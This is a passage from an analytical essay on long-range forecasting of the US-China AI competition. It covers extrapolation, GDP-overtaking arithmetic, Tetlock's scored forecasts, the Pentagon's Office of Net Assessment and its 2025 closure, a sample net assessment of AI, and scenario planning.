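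Errors in the readings grow as well. If each of the two readings has an independent error of typical size σ, and the true trend really is straight, the typical error of the forecast is

σ × √((1 + h)² + h²)

where h is the forecast's horizon divided by the time between the readings. With readings 13 months apart, an error of one point becomes 2.2 points after another 13 months and nearly 14 points after ten years.

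Extending China's lag in months may work better than extending the gap in scores. Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, and a forecaster who assumed in early 2025 that China would stay some months behind would have been right about who was ahead a year later. But three years is a short history for a twenty-year forecast, and the lag's steadiness doesn't reveal its cause. If China's laboratories trail because they lack chips, the lag will change when their chip supply changes.

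### Chips, people and money

Sources disagree even on the starting figure for computing power. Epoch's figures give the United States 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 and China about 10. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Yuxinyue Qian and Jun Liu, 2025) cites a Chinese government research academy that puts China's share of "intelligent" computing capacity at 39 per cent and America's at 31. The two estimates must count different machines. If China's stock grows 20 per cent a year faster than America's, China catches up in about eleven years from Epoch's shares, but it is already ahead on the academy's.

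Chip production is no easier to project. Chan told Congress that Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, a market in which Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. He also cited a plan by Chinese manufacturers to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Nobody could reasonably project that growth over two decades, because even a fivefold rise every two years would multiply output almost ten million times. The long-run outcome depends more on single events, above all on whether China gets its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines working. These machines print the finest circuits, and the Dutch company ASML is not allowed to sell its machines to China. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

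Talent changes more slowly, since a student who enters the field now may still be working in it in 2055. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022, and The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. American private investment in AI, however, rose from about nine times China's in 2023 to nearly twelve times in 2024, while the gap between the two countries' models was closing.

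Since the drivers point in different directions, a forecaster needs a theory of how much each one counts. Qian and Liu tried to supply one with a simulation of both economies. In it, a country's AI capability climbs an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

s(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the year when a country is halfway up it. The projection puts America's midpoint at year 3, around the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and China's at year 5, when DeepSeek's R1 came out. It uses k = 0.38 for China, based on the spread of the internet there between 2001 and 2011, and 0.30 for the United States, because a smaller share of American organisations said they regularly used generative AI.

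The forecast is that China could converge with the United States and partly surpass it. The two curves cross at t = 12.5, around 2032, only because k is 0.38 for China and 0.30 for the United States. With the same k for both countries, the United States would always stay ahead on this curve. Population and capital also affect the simulated output, but a reader learns more from asking where the 0.30 came from than from the forecast.

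### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding addresses the weighting problem by putting most of the weight on diffusion. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, contrasts this approach with an older theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, compares the older theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

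His argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and come to be used in almost every industry. Most of the gain arrives late, after firms have reorganised their work around the technology and hired people who can adapt it. A country therefore needs many competent engineers, and the schools and professional bodies that produce them, more than it needs a few brilliant ones. If one country does this better than its rivals for a generation, its productivity grows faster across the whole economy, which eventually pays for its armed forces.

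Japan is Ding's most recent test case. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) describes how American officials in the 1980s feared that Japan would become the leading economic power through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in those industries, but the United States spread computing more widely through its economy and stayed ahead. Ding expects something similar with AI, and told The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, forecasts based on laboratories and leaderboards overstate China's future strength.

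The theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and other explanations fit some of them. Japan's property and share prices collapsed around 1990 and its workforce then shrank, and either might have stopped its rise regardless of how it used computers. Controlling a narrow industry can also give a country direct leverage over its rivals. The United States has slowed Chinese AI laboratories by withholding chips, and its ability to do so does not depend on how well American hospitals and factories use AI.

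A practical objection is that existing measures of diffusion are poor. Qian and Liu report that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations regularly use generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, but that American firms lead in deep use, such as automating a whole process, by 24 per cent against 19. Elsewhere in the paper they use 15 per cent as China's adoption rate, a figure from a 2023 newspaper report. An analyst could choose among these numbers to show either country ahead.

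China's government may also be acting on the same idea. Chan describes it as more interested in using AI to improve a wide range of industries than in reaching human-level AI first. Its "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in factories, health care and public services. Ding's count of universities able to train AI engineers dates from 2020–21. If the programme works, his forecast could understate China's prospects, partly because Beijing took the problem seriously.

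### When China's economy overtakes America's

The long-range comparison with the most published forecasts is the year when China's economy will overtake America's at market exchange rates. In 2003 economists at Goldman Sachs expected this around 2040. By December 2010, after the financial crisis, *The Economist*'s best guess was 2019. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, forecast 2033 in 2019, 2028 in 2020 and 2036 in 2022. In 2023 Bloomberg Economics moved its date to the mid-2040s and expected China's lead to be small and brief.

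A date that swings by decades sounds like careless work, but arithmetic accounts for much of it:

years to overtaking ≈ ln(American GDP ÷ Chinese GDP) ÷ d

where d is the yearly difference in growth rates, measured in dollars. China's GDP was $14.58 trillion in 2019 and America's $21.54 trillion, so the logarithm is 0.39. If China grows 4 points a year faster, it overtakes in ten years, in 2029. At 2 points the date is 2039, and at 1 point it is 2058. If the advantage disappears, so does the date. A small revision to expected growth therefore moves the answer a long way, and it moves it further when the countries are growing at similar rates. A 10 per cent fall in the yuan adds about five years when the advantage is 2 points, even if nothing has changed in any Chinese factory.

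Between 2010 and 2019 the Chinese economy rose from 41 to 68 per cent of the size of the American one, a relative gain of about 5.5 per cent a year. At that pace it would have overtaken the American economy in 2026. Instead the ratio peaked at about three-quarters in 2021 and had fallen below two-thirds by 2024, as China's growth slowed, the yuan weakened and American inflation raised the dollar value of American output. The forecasts that followed the boom most closely have already proved too high. Goldman's original forecast can't be judged yet because its date has not arrived.

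Economists who adjust for China's lower prices, which let each yuan buy more, estimate that its economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s. That adjustment suits comparisons of living standards or soldiers' pay. Market exchange rates are more relevant for buying foreign chips.

### Gross and net power

The political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that GDP and military budgets are the wrong measures for comparing power because they don't deduct what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. A poor country with a huge population uses up most of its output that way, so these measures exaggerate the strength of China and India. In the nineteenth century, for example, China had a larger economy than Britain but still lost the Opium Wars.

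Those costs are hard to add up in full for many countries over two centuries, so Beckley uses a shortcut. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his 2018 book, describes it as GDP multiplied by GDP per person, where the second factor stands in for how efficiently a country turns wealth into power. With the 2019 GDP figures, and populations of about 1.41 billion for China and 330 million for the United States, China had 68 per cent of America's gross output but only about 11 per cent of its net power by this measure.

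Beckley's index equals GDP squared divided by population, so China would need an economy about twice as large as America's to match its score. If China's economy grew 2 percentage points a year faster than America's from 2019 and both populations stayed the same, China would pass the United States on GDP after 20 years and on the index after about 56.

Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than gross measures do. This is evidence that raw size misleads, though it comes from military conflict, not AI. His formula can also give odd results. If China lost a fifth of its people and its output stayed the same, its score would rise by a quarter, even if most of the remaining population were retired. Training a frontier model also takes a great deal of money and electricity in one place, and a government that rules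 many poor people can still concentrate both. The Soviet Union concentrated resources in this way to build rockets. Beckley could answer that the cost of running the rest of the country eventually weakened it, an argument that may apply better to forecasts for 2050 than for 2030.

### Twenty-five years of scored forecasts

None of these methods has a record showing how often it works. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for one, it found that most old long-range forecasts can't be scored. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which nobody can mark right or wrong. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and usually nobody had planned to check the forecasts.

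The best exception is a small side project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He questioned 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. Both groups gave the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power, and confirm it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists, who had worked on the subject, with generalists, educated professionals from other fields. The 1988 group had 4 nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group had 11 nuclear and 9 border specialists.

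Over 25 years, the change asked about happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12 per cent) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23 per cent). The five nuclear cases cover only three events, the first declared tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Its last column shows the scores for answering "no change" to every question.

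| Question and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Forecasts about both nuclear events and borders became less accurate the further ahead they reached, and accuracy fell about two and a half times faster for borders. Some accuracy remained at 25 years, when specialists had given the nuclear events that happened an average chance of 72 per cent, and those that didn't 9 per cent. Generalists had given 52 and 13 per cent. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and gave the events that happened a slightly lower average chance, 37 per cent against 41. Averaging many people's forecasts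 improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, takes up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious. A bomb needs known materials and machinery, and a specialist knows which governments want one, whereas borders change for many local reasons. The forecasts for individual countries fit this explanation. Generalists rated Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia as more likely to go nuclear than specialists did, perhaps because those countries had the money or technology and dangerous neighbours, but none of the four went nuclear. The specialists' worst mistake was giving Iran a 52 per cent chance of doing so.

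Long-range questions about AI include both kinds. Whether China can make a certain class of chip by 2035 is like the nuclear question, because engineers can list the machines China would need. Which country leads in AI in 2050 is more like the border question, because it depends on politics, wars, and companies and inventions that don't exist yet.

### Which way the forecasters erred

Forecasters overestimated nuclear proliferation over 25 years by an average of 6 percentage points. Generalists, for example, gave an average probability of about 17 per cent to events that happened 11 per cent of the time. Forecasters underestimated border changes by about 3 points, but this finding is less certain. Tetlock and colleagues treat it as statistically significant only at five years, although their 25-year interval, from 1 to 5 points too low, also excludes zero.

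The researchers had expected the specialists to exaggerate their own subject, because a nuclear expert matters more in a world full of nuclear dangers. But the specialists overestimated less than the generalists. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the generalists. The study does not support a general rule that experts or long-range forecasters inflate threats, since the direction of the bias depended on the subject.

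The study gives only weak support for finer conclusions. The forecasters worked fast, at about a country a minute, and could answer only in steps of 10 points. Someone who thought the chance was 4 per cent had to choose between 0 and 10, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. The study also used subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The lead on an AI leaderboard changes much faster, and the loss of accuracy could easily be worse for questions about it.

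Because history runs only once, forecasters with worse judgement can also score better. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon's use in combat within ten years at 5 per cent, and the generalists put it at 13 per cent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Until a rare disaster happens, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability will usually score best.

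### Adding up a yearly risk

Long forecasts need a rule for turning a risk per period into a risk over many periods. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

The formula multiplies together each year's chance that no event happens. With a 1 per cent risk each year, the chance of no event in a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 63.4 per cent. Adding the yearly risks gives 100 per cent, which is too high, and using the yearly figure for the whole century gives 1 per cent, which is far too low.

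Tetlock and colleagues checked their forecasters against this rule. Under it, a five-year chance of 10 per cent implies 19 per cent over ten years and 41 per cent over 25. Forecasters who gave an event 10 per cent or more over five years mostly raised that figure too little for 10 and 25 years, and seem to have stayed close to their first number. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. In a comparison of rivals, this habit biases long-range estimates downward. An analyst who sees a 3 per cent chance each year that China takes a clear lead in AI should put the chance over 20 years at 46 per cent, but may well write something much lower.

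The formula can also push the estimate too high, because it treats f as known. Suppose the analyst's 3 per cent is the average of two possibilities she thinks equally likely. Either China's chip industry is stuck and the yearly chance is zero, or it is not stuck and the chance is 6 per cent. The 20-year probability is zero in the first case and 71 per cent in the second, so her overall figure should be about 35 per cent. Each year that passes without a Chinese lead should also make her think the first case more likely.

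## Net assessment

Net assessment is a long-term comparison of two rivals that weighs the strengths, weaknesses and habits of each against the other's. Unlike a forecast of China's chip output, it considers how Washington will respond and what Beijing will do in return. The term comes from the Pentagon, where a small Office of Net Assessment did this work for half a century, mostly under Andrew Marshall.

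### How the method works

Marshall described what he wanted in a 1972 memorandum, *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*, while working for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff. He asked for a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including training, supply and how each side designs and buys its equipment. The comparison was meant as a diagnosis, and others would decide how many ships or divisions to buy. He conceded that hardly any methods for such assessments existed.

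The military historian Eliot Cohen later defined net assessment as the appraisal of military balances. The political scientist Stephen Rosen stressed how two defence establishments interact in peace and in war. Paul Bracken, who published a practical guide for army officers in 2006, treats it as a practice that people improve at by doing, not as a science. There is no official procedure, but the work can be broken into five steps.

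The analyst first picks a competition and a period. "Who would win a war in Europe next spring?" and "Who will be better placed in Europe in twenty years?" require different facts, because in twenty years either side could build a new air force or run short of young men. Yang Zi's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (RSIS, 2025) puts the office's usual range at 10 to 50 years ahead.

Next the analyst describes each side's forces and its habits, which are the things its organisations do repeatedly, such as buying heavy tanks or leaving decisions to generals. Marshall had studied Soviet missile forces at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He came to think that Soviet deployments were better explained as the work of large organisations with routines and budgets to protect than as one leader's plan.

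The third step is to look for trends and for asymmetries, meaning differences in kind between the two sides. Bombers are the classic example. The Soviet Union had enormous borders and bitter memories of the German surprise attack of 1941, and its air defences belonged to a separate service with its own budget. Marshall argued that a modern American bomber force would keep the Soviets spending money on air defences that they could otherwise spend on missiles or tanks. A comparison of American and Soviet bombers would not have shown this.

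The analyst then asks how each side sees the balance, because a government decides whether to start a war based on its own calculations, which may use different measures from its rival's. Finally, the analyst identifies the few factors that will determine the outcome of the competition and drops the rest.

Unlike a net assessment, an intelligence estimate describes one side. American agencies study foreign forces and mostly leave American ones to the Pentagon, so a policymaker can read hundreds of pages on a rival's new missiles without learning whether American ships can already stop them. Systems analysis, which Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the 1960s, optimises one choice. An analyst might ask which mix of missiles and bombers destroys the most targets for a given budget, and would usually treat the rival's defences as fixed, whereas in a net assessment the analyst expects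 the rival to react.

Looking at both sides removes one source of worst-case bias, since a list of a rival's strengths is less frightening beside a list of one's own. Another source remains because officers know their own army's broken trucks and missed training at first hand, but know the rival's army from parades, exercises and satellite photographs. They can easily end up comparing their own army as it is with the rival's as it is supposed to be.

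### NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The office's best-known assessment compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in central Europe. Cohen recalled it when the office closed, in *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The assessment was secret, but scholars debated the same balance publicly during the 1980s, and their debate shows how much each step can change the answer.

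In November 1988 NATO published a count of 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,424 of its own. Two months later the Pact published a count of 59,470 of its own tanks and 30,690 of NATO's. The two alliances used different rules about which tanks to include. The Pact had 3.1 times as many tanks as NATO by NATO's count, and 1.9 times as many by its own.

A military rule of thumb held that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Suppose the defender spreads out evenly, and the attacker makes do with equal numbers wherever he is not attacking. If R is the overall ratio, the share of the front on which he can reach three to one is

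f = (R − 1) ÷ 2

The share of the front is 47 per cent using the Pact's tank count and 100 per cent using NATO's. If one NATO tank was worth one and a half Pact tanks, the shares fall to 15 and 55 per cent. Some of the tanks counted were also thousands of kilometres from Germany and could not have arrived in the first days of a war.

The ratio of forces on the day of an attack also depended on whether governments acted on the first warning or waited a week, because the United States planned to have ten divisions in Europe within ten days of deciding to reinforce.

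Soviet plans habitually relied on speed, successive waves of divisions and close control from above, all of which would suffer if NATO aircraft cut the roads and radio links. Many of the later waves would have had to cross Poland, where Moscow had good reason to doubt the population's loyalty after the Solidarity protests of 1980–81.

Some senior Soviet officers were worried about American electronics while many people in the West judged the balance by counting Soviet tanks. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned publicly that precision-guided conventional weapons were approaching the effect of nuclear ones. Marshall's office followed Soviet writing on the subject closely and based its 1992 assessment of the coming change in warfare on it.

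Scholars never agreed on whether NATO could hold off a Warsaw Pact attack. John Mearsheimer and Barry Posen argued that it had a good chance. Cohen replied in 1988 that such optimists relied on simple models, looked too narrowly at the German front and assumed that NATO would mobilise in time. The war never happened, so neither judgement was tested.

### The office's history, and what happened after March 2025

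CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) traces the office to a 1973 agreement between Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger. Its author, Andrew Krepinevich, once worked there. Marshall told his staff that they were there "to inform, not to please", and they sent their reports straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that other officials could not block or weaken them. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

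A Pentagon directive defined the director's job as assessing the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities compared with those of other countries. The wording covers opportunities as well as threats, which is unusual for a body that studies rivals. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, his appointment in 2015 reflected that the defence secretary at the time wanted work on near-term threats alongside the long studies.

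On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Office of Net Assessment abolished. His memo reassigned its staff, cancelled its contracts and gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding it to fit Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's spokesman also promised that the office would be rebuilt (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

One motive was to save money. Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Hegseth in February, complaining of financial waste and asking what net assessments the office had produced since 2007. The Independent reported a claimed saving of more than $20 million a year. Yang thinks politics also played a part, and cites a Pentagon social media post that accused the office of joining in the "Russian collusion hoax", President Trump's term for the inquiry into his 2016 campaign.

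Accounts of what followed seem to conflict. In October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form. But the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), current to June 2026, lists the director's post as a former position. It records that Hegseth abolished both the post and the office, and lists no successor to Baker.

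The Pentagon was still requesting money for the Office of Net Assessment more than a year after the office's closure. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (April 2026) lists a request to Congress for $3.3 million for "ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis", after $3.5 million in 2026. *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a page on HigherGov, a site that collects budget documents, identifies this as the office's money and describes continuing studies, including one on how advances in biology might affect war.

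The most likely explanation is that a lesser office exists without a director of the old rank. The Historical Office's list covers senior posts and does not claim to be complete, so it could easily omit a small office lower down. It is harder to confirm that the budget is smaller. Spending on this line was between $3.2 million and $4.9 million a year from 2020 to 2024. This spending has hardly changed, but it is only about a sixth of the $20 million that Krepinevich mentions, so any large cut must have fallen on the rest.

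The loss of rank may matter more than the money. A director who does not report to the secretary has to get his findings past officials whose programmes he may be criticising, which Marshall's arrangement existed to prevent.

### Counterparts in Britain, the Soviet Union and China

Britain has copied the American idea most directly. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence set up the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. "Challenge" here means arguing against the ministry's own plans to find their faults.

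Soviet staff officers used the phrase "correlation of forces" for a calculated ratio of weapons on a stretch of front, with better weapons counting for more. Politicians used it for the whole contest between socialism and capitalism, including economies, alliances, popular movements and morale. In the 1970s Soviet leaders declared that this wider correlation was shifting in their favour. Official ideology held that history favoured socialism, so an analyst who found the opposite would have had trouble reporting it. Soviet analysts were under pressure to overstate their own side's strength, whereas the Pentagon is usually accused of overstating its adversary's.

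Chinese scholars began calculating "comprehensive national power" in the 1980s. Huang Shuofeng, of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, used a formula that multiplies a score for hard factors, such as industry, by a score for soft factors, such as political leadership, each with an exponent. It then multiplies the result by a coefficient for how well the state coordinates these factors. Unlike an index that adds its parts, this formula gives a country little credit for one score if the other is near zero. Someone still has to choose the exponents, though, and the resulting ranking leaves out how rivals react to each other, which was Rosen's main interest.

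### A short net assessment of American and Chinese AI

In this assessment, the competition is over which country gets more economic and military power from AI in the ten years to 2036.

The United States leads China in models by roughly half a year, and the lag has been fairly steady since 2023. American laboratories spend heavily on finding out what works, while Chinese ones follow quickly and mostly let anyone download the resulting models. Following saves the Chinese laboratories money but makes them depend on American work. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would roughly double without American models and methods to learn from, though this is a guess.

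A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so the two should be considered together. The United States has added about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China since 2022, but China has far more spare electricity. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a rating by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, cites a forecast that data centres could take up to 8 per cent of American electricity by 2030. But power shortages would have to idle 86 per cent of the American chips to bring the two countries level. If shortages stopped all American growth and China's capacity grew by 50 per cent a year, China would need about five years to catch up. Cheap power does let China run less efficient chips in larger numbers, and it would become a much bigger advantage if China solved its chip problem.

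Diffusion is hard to call, because the surveys conflict. Beijing promotes it through its "AI Plus" programme, while Washington mostly leaves it to companies.

Military adoption is harder still. The Pentagon set up a joint AI centre in 2018, replaced it with a chief digital and AI office after a December 2021 memo, and has since moved that office too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put every drone and autonomous weapons programme under one manager. The 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the $226 million it received in 2026. However, 98 per cent of the requested money is "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to provide outside the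 usual annual spending bills.

Bob Work, who was deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, thinks the United States is badly behind where it should be. In Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’* he says the country "is not ready" for a war fought with large numbers of sensors and guided weapons. The article describes American and allied forces in the Middle East firing million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones. Work does not compare them with Chinese forces, so this is evidence about only one side. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, and outsiders judge its use of AI largely from purchasing notices, journals and parades. American forces learn from real fighting, and their mistakes are public, while any similar Chinese mistakes are mostly hidden.

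Each side also depends on the other. Many Chinese laboratories train on American-designed chips, and China can't yet make the most advanced ones without foreign machines. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets of drones and guided missiles. In 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. To reduce this dependence, China is building its own chip industry and the United States is opening mines and refineries. As either succeeds, it has less to lose from cutting the other off.

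American officials watch their country's lead in models and fear losing it. Beijing treats chips as its weak point and seems to care more about wide use than about being first. Both governments could look at the same facts and conclude that they are winning, or that they are losing. A Chinese analyst who treated the $54.6 billion request as an existing capability would overestimate the United States, just as some Americans overestimate China by treating its 2030 target as already met.

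The outcome probably depends most on two factors. One is whether China can mass-produce advanced chips with its own machines before about 2032. The other is whether most of the power from AI goes to whoever has the best model in a given month, or to whoever has spent ten years fitting good-enough models into their armies and industries. The United States is the favourite if having the best model matters more, but the outcome is much more open if long-term adoption does.

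### Comparing this with a published rating

SCSP rates both the present position and the direction of the contest as "Contested," each with moderate confidence. The table breaks the balance into parts in the same style and adds something that could be checked at the end of 2030.

| Part of the balance | Position in late 2026 | Direction | Confidence | What to check in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
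| Models | United States ahead | Steady | High on position, low on direction | Which country's model is first on Epoch AI's index |
| Chips | United States far ahead | Unclear | High on position, low on direction | Whether Chinese factories sell chips made with Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Electricity | China ahead | Towards China | Moderate | How long new American data centres wait for power |
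| Diffusion | Contested | Unclear | Low | One survey of firms, with the same questions in both countries |
| Military adoption | Unclear | Rising in both | Low | How many autonomous weapons each side has in service |

"Contested" is a fair average of these rows, but the United States leads clearly on two of them and China on another. SCSP's rating also relies on evidence from 2023 and 2024, including investment figures that later data have superseded. Its evidence on models is inconsistent, as it describes leading Chinese models as competing with "second-tier" American ones, but Chinese open models as on par with closed American ones.

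A bigger problem is that the rating can hardly be proved wrong. SCSP labels its confidence a "confidence interval", which in statistics is a range of numbers, but supplies only the word "moderate". If either country had pulled a year ahead by 2027, SCSP could still defend having called the race contested in 2025. Had it given a 70 per cent chance that an American model would be first on a named index on a named date, the forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong. The confidence column in the table above has the same fault, although the last column gives a later reader something to check.

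### Secrecy, few judges and the charge of alarm

The Office of Net Assessment had these problems on a larger scale. Cohen said sometimes only one or two people read its reports. Secrecy let Marshall's staff write frankly about American weaknesses, which they could hardly have done in public. It also kept outsiders from checking the work, and a senator responsible for government oversight had to ask how many net assessments the office had produced in 18 years. The office could have scored itself in private by recording probabilities and checking them ten years later, but there is no public sign that it did.

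The work also depended on very few people, as the office had only two permanent directors in 51 years. Outside contractors did much of the research. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) lists studies the institute did for Marshall, including a 2003 report on Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine. Hiring outsiders brings in other views, but the director chose both the questions and the contractors, so agreement among their reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the people who know the office well enough to praise it have also worked for it or been paid by it.

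Critics say that net assessment leaned towards alarm. The political scientist Michael Desch argued in 2014 that Marshall's reputation exceeded his record and that his office tended to inflate threats. *Asia 2025*, a summer study that Marshall organised in 1999, supports him. It warned that a strong and stable China would keep challenging the order in East Asia, and that a weak and unstable one might be dangerous because its leaders could turn to military adventures. Each warning is reasonable alone, but together they make China a threat whatever happens to it, so no news from China could lower the estimate.

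Other work by the office looked for Soviet weaknesses, which suggests that its aim was not only to raise alarm. In the 1970s Marshall argued that the CIA was underestimating the share of Soviet output that went to the armed forces. Some in Washington took a high share as proof of aggressive intentions, but Marshall also saw it as a weakness, because an economy carrying that burden would struggle to keep up over decades.

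The main claim in favour of the Office of Net Assessment is that it saw China's rise early. Krepinevich writes that in the 1990s, when few people in Washington thought of China as a future threat, the office's analysts concluded that China meant to build the means to overturn the American-led order. Their view of China's military strength has held up well, since its forces are far stronger than they were in 1995. Their view of its intentions is harder to check, because China's aims may have changed as it grew, partly in response to American policy. The office also wasn't quite alone, since Richard Bernstein and Ross Munro published *The Coming Conflict with China* in 1997.

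One success is also weak evidence without a list of the failures. Ten independent warnings, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true, have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one success. Most of the office's other warnings are still secret, so the China forecast may show unusual judgement or may just be the one that people remember.

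## Scenario planning

A scenario planner leaves open questions such as whether China will learn to make its own advanced chips, or whether having the best model will matter more than using AI most widely. She writes a short story of the future for each combination of answers, then asks which policies would work tolerably in all of them. The stories are meant for testing plans, but people often read them as forecasts, and a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is.

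### How planners build scenarios

Planners start by listing the forces that will shape the outcome. For AI these include chip supply, electricity, talent, export rules, the pace of technical progress and the chance of a war over Taiwan. The few that are close to certain, such as China's shrinking workforce, go into every scenario. From the rest, they usually pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict, then combine two possible outcomes for each to get four scenarios, though some teams write only two or three.

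| | The best model matters most | The widest use matters most |
|---|---|---|
| **China makes its own advanced chips** | The two countries' laboratories run a close race | China's factories and army may gain most |
| **China does not** | The United States pulls ahead | Either country could lead, depending on adoption |

The writer then has to turn each box into a story without contradictions. If China lacks advanced chips in one story but still runs the world's largest data centres, the writer must explain where the chips came from.

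Next the planners test policies in each future. Strict chip controls are most useful in the bottom left box. In the top row they have lost most of their effect, and may have spurred China to build the industry that made them ineffective. Training many more ordinary AI engineers helps most in the right-hand column and does little harm in the left, so it is the more robust policy, though not the best in every box. Finally the planners choose early signs that would show which future is arriving, such as the first sale of a Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine.

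*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops in which American transport agencies followed this procedure. Shipping executives and government planners each studied one of several futures 30 years ahead. They divided 100 points among proposed roads, ports and railways according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The groups then compared results and looked for projects that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.

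Scenario planners do not have to estimate how likely each future is, and many prefer not to. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* classifies scenario work as "foresight", which aims to improve planning in the present, and separates it from forecasting.

### RAND, Shell and Global Trends

Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s. At RAND, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote sequences of imagined events that could lead to nuclear war, and borrowed the word "scenario" from film. Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil producers held back supply, and the company responded well when prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, according to Phadnis and colleagues, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios. Shell's success made the method popular,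 but one company's result is weak evidence that it works.

The best-known government scenarios are in Global Trends, a public report that the US National Intelligence Council began publishing in 1997 and updated about every four years. Old editions are hard to score for accuracy. In one of the 2004 edition's four scenarios, someone proclaims a new caliphate. The Islamic State did so in 2014, but a set of four very different scenarios has a good chance of including something that later looks prophetic. The 2008 edition described a new respiratory disease that might spread from a crowded part of Asia, such as China, before 2025. This was a good warning about Covid-19, but it appeared in a side box, outside the four main scenarios, with no probability.

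For the 2012 edition, the council asked academics to review the four earlier ones. The academics found that the reports had correctly predicted China's rise and Russia's decline, but that China had consistently risen faster than the reports expected. The intelligence agencies had therefore understated the rival they are most often accused of exaggerating. In the same edition, the council wrote that China's economy would probably overtake America's a few years before 2030. In 2024 China's economy was less than two-thirds the size of America's, so to overtake it by 2028 it would have to grow more than ten percentage points a year faster, measured in dollars. After a decade in which China had boomed, the council seems to have moved from understating its growth to overstating it.

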